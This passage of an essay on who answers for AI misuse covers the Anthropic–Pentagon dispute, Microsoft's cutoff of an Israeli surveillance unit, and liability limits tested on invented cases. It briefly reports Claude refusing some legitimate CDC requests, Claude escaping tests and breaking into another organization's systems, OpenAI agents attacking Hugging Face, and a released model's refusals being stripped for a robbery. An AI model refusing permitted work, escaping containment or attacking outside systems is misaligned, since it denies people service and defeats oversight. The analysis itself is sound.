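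Howard preferred to give everyone the full models, trusting that most people would use them to create and protect. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to fix them all, and Mythos was already finding flaws faster than they were being fixed. Cheap, supervised access for defenders and testing by outsiders would spread some of the power without giving criminals the same head start. This would not fully satisfy Howard, because somebody would still decide who counts as a defender.

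### Who decides which lawful uses to allow?

Developers already make many decisions about how their models may be used. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Anthropic's policy alone contained 69. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons and only seven mentioned surveillance. Some developers also used their policies to keep competitors or whole industries from using their models. Klyman found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

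Businesses can usually choose what to sell, and a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can try another. This is a weaker defense of a supplier's terms when only a few companies sell the best models, or when the supplier can stop a service the customer already depends on. The issue matters especially when the customer is a government, which has a better claim than a company to speak for the public but can also do far more harm.

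### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

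On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

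Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Dario Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected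 to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on.

The court record weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto in practice. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon also tested each new model before using it. But a model's training can make it refuse tasks even if no one at the company intervenes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

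On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views, failed to give the company a fair process and misapplied the procurement statute. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work.

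The cases involved different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's finding that the statute in her case required a bad motive, but decided that the statute in its own case did not. The dissenting judge thought both did. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In the meantime,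 the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but other federal agencies may use it.

Neither court decided that a developer must sell its model for every lawful purpose, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because of how Claude fails, which it understood better than the Pentagon did. Its objection to surveillance was more political, because a model might do that work very well. A company may still refuse to take part, but its refusal does little to protect the public if a competitor accepts the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Only a law could bind all the suppliers and the Pentagon.

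A former head of India's competition authority, writing in the Financial Express, drew a similar conclusion from the dispute. He argued that neither companies nor governments should control AI alone, and proposed an international agency with inspection powers, like the one for nuclear energy.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft faced a similar choice as a cloud host. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* reports that the system captured millions of calls a day and that, according to intelligence sources, officers used them to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said its reviews found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

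Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) confirmed that the company's standard terms prohibited the reported surveillance and announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services, including cloud storage and AI. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to offer its customers. He added that Microsoft had refused for more than two decades, in every country, to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

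The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. It also asked Google and Amazon how they were meeting their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. The opposing case is that an elected government at war should decide what intelligence it needs, and that a foreign company with no responsibility for the country's security should not be able to cut off a military system. That case is weaker when the people under surveillance cannot vote for that government, as most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot.

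The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft at least stopped contributing, and Bernard Williams would have thought that mattered even if another company took its place.

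Covington's final report supported parts of the Guardian's account. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the investigators used only Microsoft's business records and never examined the stored data, because Microsoft wanted to protect its customer's privacy. Microsoft then promised stricter reviews of contracts with security agencies and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

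A host can therefore act on a serious allegation without reading a customer's files, although it may have to rely on journalists to discover the problem. Microsoft could also turn off services that its military customer was already using, a power Anthropic lacked. That power is a strong reason for a host to publish its rules in advance, apply them to every government and, when lives may depend on a service, give the customer some time to replace it.

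### What victims and governments have to do

Even if suppliers behaved perfectly from now on, criminals would still have the models they have already downloaded. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cisco and Deutsche Telekom, signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reported that the signatories asked businesses to improve their own security and AI developers to build better tools for detecting attacks. They also asked governments to pay for cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack money or staff, and to help more defenders get access to advanced models.

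Some of the companies that signed had contributed to the danger. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude escaped from a test and broke into another organization's systems. It is awkward for them to ask taxpayers to fund protection against products they sell. By Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, if society has to pay for new defenses because of AI, the companies that profit from AI should contribute. The request is still reasonable, because a hospital needs the defenses now, whoever eventually pays.

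Victims' responsibilities depend on their means and on whose data they hold. UPS can hire specialists, and Carol Tomé told the New York conference that taking seven days to patch a flaw is now too slow. A small shop can turn on automatic updates, require a second login step and stop storing card numbers it doesn't need, but it can't be expected to outmatch an AI agent. Cardholders can do little beyond watching for strange charges. A shop that neglects a basic precaution should bear part of its own loss, but cardholders should not lose out because of its neglect.

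Governments also have work that no supplier can do, such as arresting hackers, negotiating with the countries that shelter them and setting legal limits on surveillance. Yet the Trump administration cut the staff of CISA, the main US cybersecurity agency, by about a third in 2025. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years.

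### Five possible limits

Each of the objections to wider responsibility suggests a place to stop:

- Knowledge: a company answers only for harm that it knew about or could have discovered with reasonable effort.
- Control: it answers only for harm that it had the power to prevent or stop.
- Size of contribution: it answers only if its product gave substantial help.
- Cost of prevention: it answers only if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, counting the burden on honest users.
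- Availability of substitutes: it answers only if withholding its product would have made the harm less likely or less severe. This is the idea of marginal risk.

If the knowledge limit covered only what a company actually knew, it would reward companies for not looking. Narayanan and Kapoor warned of this problem in testing. If a developer discovers that people can use its model for hacking and has no way to prevent this, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model, so it is better off not finding out.

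### Four cases

The table shows whether each limit would excuse the company in four invented cases. The company is a cloud host in the first two and a developer in the other two.

| Limit | Encrypted workload on rented machines | Abusive app on a managed service | Open model altered two years later | Job losses from lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, until a credible report arrives | No | No, if the misuse was foreseeable at release | No |
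| Control | No, because it can switch off the machines | No | Yes after release, but not before | No, because it could withhold the model |
| Size of contribution | Probably | No | Depends on what the stranger added | No |
| Cost of prevention | Yes for inspecting everyone, no for acting on a report | No | Yes after release, but not for cheap precautions before it | Probably |
| Substitutes | Probably | Perhaps | Probably, by the time of the attack | Probably |

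In the case of the encrypted workload, a customer rents 20 machines, encrypts everything on them and uses them to attack online shops. The host's responsibility is better judged by what it knows and how much of a burden acting would impose than by control alone, which would make it responsible from the first minute because it could have refused the customer or shut down the machines at any time. Inspecting everybody's private work would impose a huge burden on honest customers, but suspending these machines would be easy once a shop sent records of thousands of login attempts. The substitutes limit would wrongly excuse the host even then because the customer could rent elsewhere, but moving takes time, which the shop could use to close the hole.

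The abusive app turns photographs of clothed people into nude images, using a model that the host runs. The model has no information about whether the person in a photograph consented. But the host can read the app's advertising and screen its images, and it earns money from each image. Narayanan and Kapoor think that refusing to produce any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. The host's only excuse is that downloadable models are available, and it is a weak one because many people who would tap a button in an app would never install and run a model themselves.

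The altered model is a harder case because the answer depends on whether one looks at the day of release or the day of the harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and two years later a stranger removes its refusals and uses it to rob a company. The developer had complete control before releasing the model, when there may have been nothing comparable to download. By the time of the robbery, it has no control over the stranger's copy, and free models released since then are probably better at hacking. It is fairer to judge the developer by what it could have known and done on the day of release. If it tested the model and filtered the training data, it shouldn't have to pay for what a stranger did two years later. If it skipped a cheap precaution that would have prevented the robbery, the delay doesn't excuse it, though it makes the victim's case harder to prove. The developer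 should also warn people about serious weaknesses it discovers later, since it can do that without controlling the copies.

None of the five limits accounts for job losses. Suppose a company replaces 100 employees, who together earn $5 million a year, with a model that costs $1 million. The developer knew this would happen, advertised the savings and supplied the means, so knowledge, control and size of contribution all count against it. Yet few people would say that it wronged the employees the way a careless developer wrongs the victim of a hack. If those three factors were enough to make it liable, the makers of tractors and spreadsheets should also have paid everyone whose work their products replaced.

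The cases differ in the kind of harm. A hacked shop loses something that others have no right to take, but an employee generally has no right to stop an employer from buying a cheaper alternative. Economists also distinguish losses that come through prices and wages from externalities such as smoke, because somebody else gains what the loser gives up. If the 100 employees are out of work for six months on average, they lose $2.5 million in pay during the first year, while their former employer saves $4 million. The savings could compensate them fully and leave $1.5 million, but nothing in the transaction requires anyone to compensate them.

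The developer still owes the public honesty about which jobs its models can do, so that people have time to prepare. But it is poorly placed to run compensation for lost jobs, because it would have to work out which losses came from its own model, which came from a rival's and which would have happened anyway. A government can tax the gains to pay for unemployment benefits and retraining without tracing each lost job to a particular model.
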